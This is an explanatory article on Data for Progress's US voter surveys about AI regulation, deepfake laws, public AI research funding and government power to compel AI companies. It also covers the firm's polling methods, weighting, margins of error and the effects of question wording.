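# Data for Progress surveys on AI regulation and trust in AI companies

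## Data for Progress and how its AI surveys are made

Data for Progress is an American progressive think tank and polling firm. Since March 2023 it has surveyed US voters about artificial intelligence (AI), including whether a federal agency should regulate AI and whether the government should be able to force companies to hand it over for military use. It surveys likely voters, the people a pollster judges likely to vote in the next election, who are a narrower group than registered voters or all adults. Campaigners use the results. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants much stricter AI rules, included two of the surveys in its memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026).

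### The organisation and its partners

The activist Sean McElwee, the computational scientist Colin McAuliffe and the political scientist Jon Green founded Data for Progress in 2018. Within three years the White House was reading its polls and the Democratic leader in the Senate was holding news conferences with its staff. McElwee left in November 2022, amid allegations of betting on elections and of manipulating polls to suit those bets, after senior colleagues threatened to resign together. Data for Progress's first AI survey came four months later. In 2025 it named Ryan O'Donnell, a specialist in survey methods who had worked on its election polling since 2019, as its next executive director.

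Idealist's *Data for Progress*, the organisation's profile on a non-profit jobs site, says it "measures — and moves — public opinion" on behalf of the progressive movement. Two non-profits support the work: an education fund with charitable status and another that American tax law allows to lobby more freely. After the November 2026 midterms, the staff celebrated the Democratic victory in their newsletter, *blue? for november? groundbreaking!* (2026), and credited it to economic populism, with Big Tech and data centre developers among those cast as villains in the campaign.

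*Polling for Progress*, by staff members Mulholland and Deiseroth, explains how the polls are used. Organisers take a favourable result to a hesitant politician and argue that the policy is safe to back. Polls also help campaigns choose their words and help progressives decide which candidate to unite behind. An unfavourable result shows organisers where they still need to change opinion. These uses don't make the numbers wrong, but they give the firm and its partners a reason to prefer some questions to others and to publicise some answers more than others. Chris Skovron of Civiqs, a polling company that worked with Data for Progress, told the Columbia Journalism Review, "They have an agenda, but what they are doing is methodologically sound."

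Data for Progress ran several of its AI surveys with a partner. In a notice advertising for a new director, it called itself "a key partner to movement organizations" (Data for Progress, 2025), and it also sells polling and message testing. Write-ups of joint surveys usually credit both organisations. For example, *Likely Voters Are Split on Their Approval of Big Tech Companies* (Fairclough, 2024) introduced "new polling from Data for Progress and Accountable Tech". Accountable Tech campaigns for tighter control of technology companies. The article does not say who paid for the polling. Partners can also help shape how the results are presented. In a post about its software, Data for Progress explained that staff and partners take charts and documents through repeated drafts, and that a six-character code on each one lets the firm trace it back to the survey data.

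The crosstabs, which are tables that break a result down by party, age, education and so on, can include results missing from the articles. Fairclough reported that 39 percent of voters were less likely to buy a new iPhone after hearing that it would include ChatGPT. The crosstabs from Data for Progress (2024) show that 26 percent were more likely to buy one and 35 percent said the news would not affect their decision.

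Demand Progress is a separate organisation from Data for Progress. According to Demand Progress (2025), David Segal and the technologist Aaron Swartz founded it in 2010, it campaigns on surveillance, online privacy and corporate power, and Sean Vitka has been its executive director since March 2025. It has commissioned Data for Progress but has also used other pollsters. For instance, Tavern Research fielded the November 2025 survey of 2,257 likely voters that Demand Progress publicised in its campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws.

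### From a web panel to a weighted sample

Data for Progress prints much the same method note on its crosstabs from survey to survey. Data for Progress (2026) asked 1,251 likely voters in March 2026 about military and surveillance uses of AI. The respondents came from web panels and answered in English. The firm weighted the sample by age, gender, education, race, geography and recalled presidential vote, and gave a margin of error of ±3 percentage points. Data for Progress (2025), a survey of 1,257 likely voters that the magazine *Jacobin* published, has the same note.

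A web panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer online surveys. Its members are not drawn at random from the population, so it is not a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Fischer, the lead methodologist at Data for Progress, described the firm's procedure before the 2022 elections in *How We’re Thinking About Polling the Midterms*. The firm buys access to respondents through several online marketplaces and sets quotas to limit how many come from any one group. It then disqualifies or marks down people who fail checks on attention, truthfulness and speed. Fischer noted that it is difficult to keep out professional survey-takers without also losing genuine respondents of low socioeconomic status.

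Data for Progress then weights the responses, counting some more than others, so that the sample matches the makeup of likely voters. If college graduates are half of the respondents but only 36 percent of likely voters, each graduate gets a weight of 0.72 (36 divided by 50) and each non-graduate a weight of 1.28 (64 divided by 50). To match several characteristics at once, Data for Progress uses raking, which adjusts the weights to fit one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until they all fit. Fischer's version keeps the weights as close to equal as it can and limits how high or low they can go. The targets come from a commercial voter file, census data and a model of turnout, so they depend partly on a prediction of who will vote.

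The crosstabs do not list party among the weighting variables. The party columns are based on how respondents describe themselves, regardless of registration, and group independents with supporters of third parties. Wave Polling and Research's *August 7–11, 2026 Poll of U.S. Registered Voters* (2026) instead counts independents who lean towards a party as members of that party, which leaves a smaller and probably less political group of independents. A difference between two pollsters' results for independents may therefore be due only to how each defines the group.

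Weighting cannot change which graduates, or which Republicans, joined the panel, so those who did have to represent all the others. This is a concern for surveys about AI because people who fill in online surveys may well be more at ease with new technology than people of the same age and education who would never sign up. If so, the weighted result is off, and interviewing more panel members won't make it more accurate. The University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *Research Highlight* (2025) describes the hardest version of the problem, in which a person's chance of responding depends on what the survey is measuring. Standard weighting may fail in that case, and Brady West and Rebecca Andridge have developed statistical measures to detect and adjust for the problem.

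Data for Progress's 2020 polls understated Republican support. Mulholland and Deiseroth admitted that the polls had not accounted enough for how eager Democrats were to take the firm's surveys. The firm responded by weighting with zip codes, using more language that appeals to conservatives and limiting the number of likely Democratic activists. Its 2022 polls then overstated Republican support. Election results make such errors visible, but there is no comparable check on a survey question about AI regulation.

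### Margins of error

The margin of error is the range within which one would expect random sampling alone to move a result, usually at 95 percent confidence. For a share *p* of *n* respondents the formula is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5. With 1,251 respondents, it is then about ±2.8 points, which Data for Progress rounds to ±3. Smaller groups have wider margins. The March 2026 crosstabs give a weighted count of 277 for independents and third-party supporters, and the same formula gives a margin of about ±5.9 points, though the number of people actually interviewed may differ a little from the weighted count. Data for Progress leaves out any subgroup of fewer than 50 people, and a group of 50 would have a margin of about ±14 points.

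Much of its reporting uses net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. A net figure is less certain than either of the shares behind it, because one person who moves from "agree" to "disagree" lowers the first share and raises the second. With shares *p₁* and *p₂* the margin is:

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

On one question in the March 2026 survey, the topline (the result for the whole sample) was 39 percent in agreement and 53 percent against, a net of −14. With a sample of 1,251, the formula gives a margin of about ±5.3 points, so sampling error alone leaves a range from roughly −19 to −9. The majority against is still clear, but a second survey with a net of −10 would not be evidence that opinion had moved.

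All of these figures are too small, because weighting widens the margin. When some answers count for more than others, the sample carries less information than its size suggests. In the example of the graduates, correcting for a single characteristic would leave 1,251 interviews with as much information as about 1,160 equally weighted ones. Wave Polling and Research weighted on ten characteristics and calculated that its 1,591 respondents were equivalent to 1,097, a loss of nearly a third, which raised the margin from ±2.5 points to ±2.96. *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo, 2026) reported a margin of ±3.84 points for 1,000 likely voters, where the simple formula gives ±3.1.

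Data for Progress publishes only the margin "associated with the sample size". If its weights cost as much precision as those of Wave Polling and Research, the margins would look like this:

| Result | Simple margin | Margin after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| One share, 1,251 respondents | ±2.8 | ±3.3 |
| One share, subgroup of 277 | ±5.9 | ±7.1 |
| Net of −14, 1,251 respondents | ±5.3 | ±6.3 |
| Change in one share between two surveys of 1,251 | ±3.9 | ±4.7 |

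Even the figures in the right-hand column assume that the web panel is a random sample. Wave Polling and Research warns that the real error also comes from people who decline to answer, people the panel never reaches, mistakes in what respondents report about themselves, and errors in the weighting targets.

### How the questions work

Wording can change a result by more than any of these margins. Suppose a pollster wants to know what voters think of a law on AI testing. A plain version of the question would be "Do you support or oppose requiring outside experts to test powerful AI models before companies release them?"

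An informed question gives respondents facts or arguments first: "Some researchers warn that powerful AI models could help criminals attack hospitals and banks. Do you support or oppose requiring outside experts to test these models before companies release them?" Support will probably be higher than it would be without the warning. The result shows what voters think after hearing the warning, which is useful to a campaign that plans to broadcast it, but it is weaker evidence of what they think today. Pollsters often have to explain something. *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* (Kacholia, March 2023) found that 55 percent of voters had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT, so most of the sample needed a description before they could give an opinion on it. It then matters whether the description favours one side. The example above includes the warning but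 leaves out a point that an opponent of the law would want voters to hear, that testing could delay useful products.

A forced choice asks respondents to pick the closer of two statements. On AI regulation, the pair might be "Outside experts should test powerful AI models before release, even if this slows companies down" and "Companies should be free to release AI models without outside tests, so that America stays ahead." Each statement ties a policy to a reason or a cost, and someone who dislikes both must pick the less bad one or say "don't know". Data for Progress tells respondents to choose the statement that comes closest to their view "even if neither is exactly right". A 70 percent share for the first statement is therefore not the same as 70 percent support for a law requiring outside tests.

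A pollster can measure the effect of wording with a split sample, in which randomly chosen halves see different versions of a question. If half of 1,250 respondents saw the plain question and half the informed one, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5.5 points, and a much larger gap would be the effect of the warning. Data for Progress has done this with the minimum wage. It asked half of a sample about a rise to $9.50 an hour followed by yearly increases of $1.50, and found that describing the increase as gradual made a $15 minimum more popular.

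Data for Progress (2024) used a less controlled design to test support for a proposal to spend nearly $32 billion of public money on AI research. It asked the same 1,225 people about the proposal three times, first plainly, then as a forced choice about whether safety laws should come first, and finally after a sentence on the industry's lobbying. A shift between the first and third answers could come from the information about lobbying, from having just read about safety laws, or from a wish to respond to new information when a pollster supplies it. A split sample would have separated these explanations.

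### The AI surveys

In *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Fairclough and Blank presented the February 2024 survey on political deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people) as joint work with Accountable Tech. The dates and sample size below come from Seven Letter's slide deck *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024). The deck includes a Data for Progress question on the same subject from the same month, which almost certainly comes from the same survey.

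| Field dates | Likely voters | Partner | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | – | None named | ChatGPT, the pace of AI development, a federal AI agency |
| February 2–5, 2024 | 1,225 | Accountable Tech | Deepfakes and elections |
| June 20–24, 2024 | 1,211 | Accountable Tech | AI features in consumer products |
| June 26–27, 2024 | 1,225 | Accountable Tech | Federal spending on AI research, industry lobbying |
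| February 2026, compared with December 2025 | – | None named | AI and the economy |
| March 6–8, 2026 | 1,251 | Demand Progress | Government access to AI for military use and surveillance |

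## Support for a federal agency and new AI laws

Data for Progress first asked voters about AI in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The survey covered four policies: slowing AI down, creating a federal agency to regulate it, making companies disclose the data they train it on, and taking antitrust action against large technology companies. Each had more supporters than opponents. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers except on the agency, where Democrats were much more supportive.

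### The March 2023 survey

Kacholia's article, published on May 10, 2023, presents the results in this order: what voters had heard about ChatGPT, how they felt about it, whether AI progress should slow down, the federal agency, training data and antitrust. If the questionnaire had the same order, voters had thought about the risks of AI before they reached the question about the agency.

Respondents read about what ChatGPT could do and how it might affect different industries before saying how they felt about it. Most had never heard of it, so this description was probably all they knew. When asked how it might affect their lives, 47 percent said they were "concerned", 19 percent "indifferent" and 16 percent "scared". Voters aged 18 to 34 were more positive, with 32 percent concerned, 21 percent excited and 21 percent optimistic. Among voters over 65, 55 percent were concerned.

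Fifty-six percent of respondents preferred the US to slow down AI progress, even if that meant sacrificing short-term growth and international competitiveness. Republicans were slightly more in favour than Democrats, but the six-point gap could be due to chance in a survey of about 1,250 people.

The agency question was more specific than the slowdown question, which voters could support without deciding who should bring a slowdown about. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had proposed the agency in the *New York Times* that January. Staffed by AI experts, it would set standards for how companies create and use AI systems and respond quickly as the technology changed.

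| Policy, March 2023 | All voters | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down AI progress, even at a cost | 56% | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| Create a federal AI agency (net support) | +35 | +63 | – | +18 |
| Make companies disclose training data | 79% | 83% | 78% | 76% |
| Take antitrust action against major tech companies | 66% | 64% | 66% | 67% |

Kacholia's text gives only net figures for the agency. The share in favour depends on how many people had no opinion:

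support = (100 − don't know + net) / 2

If between 10 and 20 percent of voters answered "don't know", roughly 58 to 63 percent supported the agency. Under the same assumption, 49 to 54 percent of Republicans supported it, so Republican supporters outnumbered opponents but may not have been a majority. If the sample had the same mix of parties as the March 2026 survey, net support among independents was roughly +19, almost the same as among Republicans. Strong support for the agency therefore came mostly from Democrats.

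Using net support also exaggerates the party gap relative to the other rows of the table. The 45-point gap in net support corresponds to a gap of about 22 or 23 points in the share in favour. That is still about three times the seven-point gap on training data and far larger than the three-point gap on antitrust.

### Why the agency divides the parties

A new agency would make the federal government bigger, and many Republicans dislike giving it more money, staff or power to write rules, whatever the subject. Antitrust action needs no new agency, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission already enforce the antitrust laws. A disclosure rule places a duty on companies, and voters can support one without thinking much about who would enforce it.

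Antitrust also appeals to Republicans who distrust the technology industry. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes a possible alliance in Congress between progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to curb the influence of large technology companies. The antitrust result, with about two thirds of each party in favour, suggests that voters would support such an alliance. However, respondents read about the ownership of AI models like ChatGPT before answering, which may have increased support. Someone who has just learned that Microsoft has a major stake in OpenAI has more reason to see AI as a monopoly problem.

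Another possible reason for the gap is that a Democrat had proposed the agency and Joe Biden, as president, would have chosen its first head. The 2023 survey does not distinguish dislike of a larger government from dislike of Biden's government, but a later result suggests that the latter mattered. In March 2026, under President Trump, 55 percent of Republicans and 27 percent of Democrats agreed in a survey by Data for Progress (2026) that the government should be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access to their technology for military operations. Republicans' usually more favourable view of the military could also explain this difference, but the result does show that many Republicans will accept a great deal of federal power over AI companies for some purposes.

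A split-sample survey could test the reason for the party gap by asking half of the respondents about an agency under a director chosen by the president and the other half about a commission with members from both parties. If the gap nearly disappeared in the second half, the main objection would be to who controls the agency, whereas an unchanged gap would mean the objection is to having one at all.

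Congress has not created the agency, but MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 percent of voters in an October 2026 poll wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI.

### Specific laws in the 2024 surveys

Data for Progress surveyed 1,231 likely voters from January 31 to February 1, 2024, just before its February survey with Accountable Tech. The two surveys asked about more specific measures than the 2023 survey had, including several on deepfakes.

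In the Accountable Tech survey, respondents read a short description of deepfakes and said how worried they were about fakes of candidates in that year's election. Eighty percent were very or somewhat concerned. The survey also asked whether AI companies should have to label AI-generated content "used to influence an election". Seven Letter's slides show that respondents had to choose between two statements that were identical except for the word "not". Neither gave a reason or mentioned a drawback, so in practice it was a yes-or-no question. Respondents favoured a requirement by 83 percent to 10, including 85 percent of Democrats, 84 percent of independents and 81 percent of Republicans.

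Voters had a practical reason to want labels. In the other survey, only 11 percent said they could tell whether AI had generated an image, video or audio clip. Half said it would depend, and 30 percent said they could not. Even among voters under 45, only 18 percent were confident.

Fairclough and Blank also reported that at least 80 percent of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike in that survey supported requiring people who make fake media of someone to disclose that it is fake, for instance with a watermark. Several state legislatures were considering such a requirement. At least 85 percent of each group supported the DEFIANCE Act, a bill from senators of both parties that would let people sue someone who had used AI to make sexually explicit images of them without their consent.

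A bill like this was very likely to poll well, because its description includes a clear victim and a wrongdoer, and the words "without their consent" leave little room for disagreement. The survey also came soon after AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread widely on X. The result is good evidence that voters want a remedy for this particular harm, but it is weak evidence on whether they want a regulator with broad powers over AI. Supporters of the right to sue may prefer it to a regulator because it leaves the matter to the courts.

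The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026.

### Biden's executive order

The survey of January 31 to February 1 also asked about three parts of the executive order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023. Respondents were first told that "the Biden administration has taken new actions" on AI, then asked whether they supported or opposed each action.

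| Action | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of AI in critical government sectors | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| Create a national research database for AI data, software and models | 68% | 16% | 15% |
| Hire more AI professionals and data scientists across the federal government | 57% | 28% | 15% |

The same people answered all three questions after the same introduction, so Biden's name cannot explain why opposition to hiring was nearly twice as high as opposition to risk assessments. The most likely explanation is that hiring means a larger federal workforce. This supports the first explanation for the party gap on the agency, since Lieu's proposal would also have added federal staff.

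Biden's name probably affected the overall level of support, because some Democrats will approve of an action he took and some Republicans will disapprove for the same reason. Fairclough and Blank mention that majorities of independents supported the three actions but give no figures for Republicans, perhaps because at least one action lacked majority support among them. A version without Biden's name would have better measured what voters thought of the actions themselves.

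President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Arguments that the questions left out

The labelling question and the questions on Biden's order included no arguments against the measures and no estimate of their cost. Opponents could point out that a company that makes an image generator often cannot know whether a customer will use a picture to influence an election, and that people who want to deceive voters can remove a label or use a tool that never adds one. A requirement to mark all fake media could also cover obvious satire, and hiring data scientists costs public money. Many respondents will not have thought of these points themselves, particularly in 2023, when the subject was new to most of them.

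The question on slowing AI down, the only one that clearly mentioned a downside, had the lowest support of the three 2023 questions reported as percentages. Voters may have been put off by the loss of growth, or they may have found a slowdown more drastic than a disclosure rule. Without a version of the question that left out the downside, there is no way to tell.

Other pollsters have tested whether support for AI rules holds after people are given an opposing argument. In September 2023, the research firm SSRS asked 1,006 adults for Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) whether the government should have its own AI experts instead of relying on consultants and technology companies. After a "big government" counterargument, 62 percent said yes, five points more than Data for Progress found for hiring AI staff without a counterargument. The two surveys questioned different groups, but the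 alternatives offered probably matter more. Vanderbilt's respondents chose between government experts and outside experts with their own interests, while Data for Progress asked only whether the government should hire more people.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a longer briefing. Its questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2024) told 3,610 registered voters that AI had made many industries more efficient and could lead to new life-saving drugs, earlier detection of tumours and fewer road deaths. It also cited expert estimates that AI would add several trillion dollars to the global economy. Very large majorities of both parties still favoured seven proposals on deepfakes and on AI systems whose decisions could cause harm. In a survey described in the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor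 the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties favoured five proposals before Congress.

These surveys make it unlikely that Data for Progress's majorities for specific laws depended on leaving out opposing arguments. The 83 percent support for labelling might fall somewhat if respondents heard why labelling is difficult, but it would have to drop by more than 30 points to lose its majority. Support for the agency is more vulnerable to opposing arguments. Only about half of Republicans may have supported it in 2023, and Republican voters tend to find warnings about costly new bureaucracies convincing.

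### Later questions on taxes and state laws

Data for Progress polled voters on AI policy again in June 2024, asking whether safety laws should come before federal money for AI research. According to Public Citizen, a February 2026 Data for Progress survey found that 46 percent of voters thought AI would hurt the economy, up nine points from December 2025, and 28 percent expected it to help, down eight points. Both changes are larger than sampling error would normally produce.

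Around the middle of 2026, Data for Progress announced results on a tax on AI companies. Support depended on how the government would spend the money:

| Use of the tax | Support |
|---|---|
| Job training for displaced workers | 74% |
| A job creation programme | 74% |
| Expanded unemployment insurance | 70% |
| Universal basic income | 59% |

The tax falls on AI companies in every case, so the 15-point difference between job training and a basic income must come mainly from what voters think of the programmes. The 74 percent figure therefore measures support for the tax and job training together. Some of those voters presumably like job training and do not mind who pays for it, while others want to tax AI companies and would accept almost any use of the money. Data for Progress could separate support for the tax from support for the programmes by asking about the tax alone and about each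 programme with a different source of funding.

The most heated dispute over AI law in 2025 was whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in July. AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* describes the executive order Trump signed in December, under which the administration would draft a federal framework to override state and local AI laws.

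Campaigners against such a ban have cited polls by other firms. Public Citizen's memo relies on polls by YouGov and Echelon Insights, and Demand Progress relies on its Tavern Research survey. Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* reported that 70 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of independents in the Tavern survey wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a ban, while 15 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of independents wanted them to support one.

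The questionnaire, published by Demand Progress (2025), included opposing arguments. One question said that Republicans wanted to put the ban into the annual defence bill because they considered progress in AI essential to national security. It also gave the Democrats' reply that the defence bill should not carry "unrelated and unpopular provisions". Respondents therefore learned which party held each view and that Democrats considered the ban unpopular. Another question asked whether Democratic leaders should "work hard to block" the Republican policy or work with the Trump administration on a compromise. A Democrat could easily choose the first answer out of dislike for Trump, without having a particular opinion on whether Congress or the states should regulate AI.

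## Trust in AI companies, Congress and the government

A search of Data for Progress's published work found no direct question about whether voters trust technology companies to regulate themselves, though the firm may have asked one without publishing it. Its published surveys cover related subjects: the AI features that large technology companies add to their products, public money for AI research, and the government's power to override an AI company's limits on the use of its technology. The answers are only indirect evidence about trust, because voters could have had other reasons for them.

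Other pollsters have asked about trust more directly. The Tavern Research survey of November 2025 began by asking whether voters trusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety". Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 12 percent trusted them and 70 percent distrusted them. Trust was 8 percent among Democrats, 9 percent among independents and 18 percent among Republicans, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. In an earlier AI Policy Institute poll, 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

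A voter who doubts that companies put safety first may also expect Congress to write bad rules. Readers can't use Data for Progress's results to compare trust in companies with trust in the government, because its questions on companies, Congress and the government all differ in wording and subject.

### AI features in consumer products

In their survey of June 20–24, 2024, Data for Progress and Accountable Tech asked voters whether they approved of "Big Tech companies including AI features in their products and platforms", such as Instagram adding Meta AI to its search bar. Fairclough described the answers as approval or disapproval of the companies' investment in AI. The question mentioned that investment, but it was about the features themselves.

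The crosstabs from Data for Progress (2024) show an almost even split, with larger differences by age than by party:

| Group | Approve | Disapprove | Net | Used such features often or sometimes in the past month | Interested in using them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 46% | 45% | +1 | 34% | 37% |
| Democrats | 52% | 39% | +13 | 43% | 45% |
| Independents | 40% | 48% | −8 | 25% | 32% |
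| Republicans | 43% | 51% | −8 | 33% | 31% |
| Under 45 | 59% | 32% | +27 | 52% | 51% |
| 45 and over | 40% | 51% | −11 | 27% | 30% |

The simple margin of error on the net figure is about ±8 points for Democrats, ±9 for Republicans and ±11 for independents. Democrats therefore probably approved on balance, but Republicans and independents may have been evenly divided. The 38-point gap between younger and older voters is much too large to be due to chance. Age may explain some of the party gap, since Democratic voters tend to be younger, but the crosstabs do not break down each party by age.

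Answers to the question about buying an iPhone with ChatGPT differed similarly by age. Among voters under 45, 42 percent said the feature made them more likely to buy one and 34 percent said less likely. Among older voters, 18 percent said more likely and 42 percent said less likely.

Forty-six percent of voters approved of the features but only 37 percent were interested in using them, so at least 9 percent approved without saying they were interested. Many voters had little recent experience with what they were judging, as 39 percent had not used such features at all in the past month and another 26 percent had used them rarely.

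These results are weak evidence about trust, because the questions did not mention safety, privacy or who should set the rules. Someone may dislike AI in a search bar because it gets in the way, and someone who enjoys an image generator may still want outside experts to test it. The results do show that in mid-2024 voters had not turned against AI products as such, which makes it less likely that support for regulation came only from dislike of the technology.

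### Public money for AI research

Two days after that survey ended, Data for Progress and Accountable Tech began another, on a plan from Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader. Schumer's policy roadmap, published in May, called for $32 billion a year for AI research and development, according to Accountable Tech's *Public Support for AI Consumer Protections* (2024).

In the first question, Data for Progress asked about spending "nearly $32 billion of taxpayer money" and did not mention Schumer or that the spending would be annual. Thirty-four percent supported the proposal and 60 percent opposed it, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Opponents may have distrusted AI companies, but they may also have wanted lower public spending or thought highly profitable companies could pay for their own research.

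Respondents next read that some advocates wanted public money to go to AI companies "like Amazon and Google" only after Congress had passed safety laws. Asked to choose between two statements, 73 percent said Congress should not fund AI research until it passes laws requiring companies to follow safety guidelines and have third parties test their products before sale, while 18 percent said Congress should fund the research whether or not it passes such laws.

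| June 26–27, 2024 | All voters | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose the spending | 60% | 54% | 63% | 66% |
| No funding until safety laws pass | 73% | 71% | 74% | 74% |
| Fund research regardless | 18% | 20% | 15% | 18% |

The 73 percent figure is weaker evidence of support for safety laws than it appears, because anyone who opposed the spending for any reason could choose the statement that safety laws should come first without caring about the laws. For example, a voter who opposed both government funding for AI research and new AI laws had no other option except "don't know".

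The crosstabs limit how much of this result opposition to the spending can explain. Even if every opponent chose "no funding until safety laws pass", they would account for only 60 of the 73 points, so at least 13 percent of voters must have chosen it without opposing the spending in the first question. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 17 percent among Democrats, 11 percent among independents and 8 percent among Republicans. The true figures may be much higher. However, the three groups could have given nearly identical answers for different reasons, and Republicans' answers in particular could mostly reflect opposition to the spending.

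A third option, that Congress should not fund AI research at all, would have helped. Data for Progress offered a similar option in March 2026, when it asked about the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which allows some surveillance without a warrant. Twelve percent wanted Congress to renew the law unchanged, 37 percent wanted it renewed only with restrictions on buying personal data, and another 37 percent did not want it renewed. Without that third option, up to 74 percent might have chosen the restrictions, including the 37 percent who did not want the law renewed.

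Accountable Tech wrote that 73 percent of respondents in the 2024 survey "agreed with" the statement about safety laws, but they had chosen it as the closer of two options to their view. The question did not measure support for the laws themselves, though a majority may well have supported them, as the University of Maryland's surveys of similar proposals suggest.

### The effect of lobbying

After the forced choice, Data for Progress told respondents that large technology firms had spent $64 million before the plan's release lobbying members of Congress, "including Senator Chuck Schumer". It then asked again about the $32 billion. Support fell from 34 to 25 percent and opposition rose from 60 to 68 percent.

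| Net support for the spending | First answer | After the lobbying text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | −26 | −43 | −17 |
| Democrats | −16 | −28 | −12 |
| Independents | −32 | −52 | −20 |
| Republicans | −36 | −52 | −16 |

The 17-point fall cannot be attributed to the lobbying text alone, because the same people answered both times. The forced choice had just described Amazon and Google as possible recipients of the money, and the second version of the question began "Having read more", which encourages people to reconsider.

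On the other hand, people often like to appear consistent, so respondents who had supported the plan minutes earlier may have been reluctant to change their answer. The true effect of the lobbying text could therefore be larger or smaller than 17 points.

Data for Progress could have isolated that effect with a split sample, asking everyone the same earlier questions and then asking half about the spending with the lobbying text and half without it. Both halves would have read about Amazon and Google and faced the same pressure to be consistent, so any difference beyond chance would have come from the text. With about 612 people in each half, a 17-point gap in net support would have been well outside the margin of error of about ±10 points.

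Even then, it would be unclear which part of the text mattered. The amount of money or Schumer's name might have put people off. If Schumer's name were the main cause, Republicans would probably have shifted much more than Democrats, but the two shifts differed by only four points. However, more Republicans had opposed the plan from the start, so fewer were left to change their minds.

Only the last question in this survey used the word "trust". It asked voters whether knowing that companies try to lobby elected officials affected their trust in those officials' legislation on the companies' industry. Sixty percent said it lowered their trust, including 51 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of independents and 66 percent of Republicans. Another 26 percent said it made no difference, and 8 percent said it increased their trust. Among voters aged 45 and over, 67 percent said their trust fell,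 compared with 44 percent of those under 45.

Sixty percent of respondents said that lobbying lowered their trust, but support for the spending fell by only nine points. The two figures can both be right, because most voters already opposed the plan and could only become more strongly opposed. The share who were strongly opposed rose from 30 to 37 percent.

The question measured trust in legislation rather than in AI companies, and it did not distinguish between laws that help an industry and laws that restrain it. Someone who thinks lobbyists write the laws may also be suspicious of an AI safety law, especially one that large companies support. Campaigners who want Congress to regulate AI can use the 60 percent figure to argue against a subsidy, but it also suggests that voters may doubt whether Congress can write safety rules independently of the industry.

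### Government access to AI

In a March 2026 survey with Demand Progress, Data for Progress asked about government power over AI companies. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to end a $200 million contract with the AI company Anthropic unless it gave the military broader access to its Claude models. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) explains that Anthropic refused to let the models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued on March 9, according to Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026).

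Data for Progress finished interviewing the day before the lawsuit. Its questions did not mention Anthropic or President Trump, and each included one reason from the government and one objection from AI companies. In the military question, the government's reason was the need for an advantage over "countries like China and Russia", and the companies objected to weapons that kill without human approval. In the question on personal data, the government's reason was the search for national security threats, and the companies' concern was the analysis of Americans' locations, web browsing and phone records.

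Respondents then said whether the government should be able to compel companies to provide unrestricted access for each purpose. The crosstabs from Data for Progress give these results:

| Compel unrestricted access | All voters | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military operations: agree | 39% | 27% | 27% | 55% |
| Military operations: disagree | 53% | 67% | 62% | 36% |
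| Military operations: net | −14 | −40 | −35 | +19 |
| Citizens' personal data: agree | 29% | 23% | 17% | 40% |
| Citizens' personal data: disagree | 66% | 74% | 76% | 52% |
| Citizens' personal data: net | −37 | −51 | −59 | −12 |

Republicans' answers depended most on the purpose. They favoured compulsion for military operations but opposed it for analysing personal data, a change of 31 points in net agreement. At least 15 percent of Republicans must have accepted it for the military but not for personal data. Loyalty to the administration cannot fully explain their views, since the same administration would gain the power in both cases. Concern about privacy probably explains much of the difference, though the second question may also have been more alarming because it included a long list of personal records.

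Both questions asked about "unrestricted" access, an extreme version of the policy, so the opposition in the results may not extend to a more limited power. Someone who disagreed might still allow the government to demand access in a declared war or with a court order.

Demand Progress overstated the results when it announced that majorities opposed the government's "plans to use their AI for military and surveillance purposes". The questions were about forcing companies to supply AI, and a voter can object to that while still wanting the armed forces to use AI under contract. In its press release, Demand Progress also reported that 52 percent of Republicans opposed compulsion for personal data but left out the 55 percent who supported it for military operations.

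Other organisations' polls on the dispute found opinion less one-sided. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reported a February 25 survey of 1,976 adults, conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Forty-five percent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply, and 35 percent supported it. Fifty-seven percent of Democrats were opposed, compared with 29 percent of Republicans, a gap about as large as the one on Data for Progress's military question. Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters on March 8–12 and found that nearly half sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

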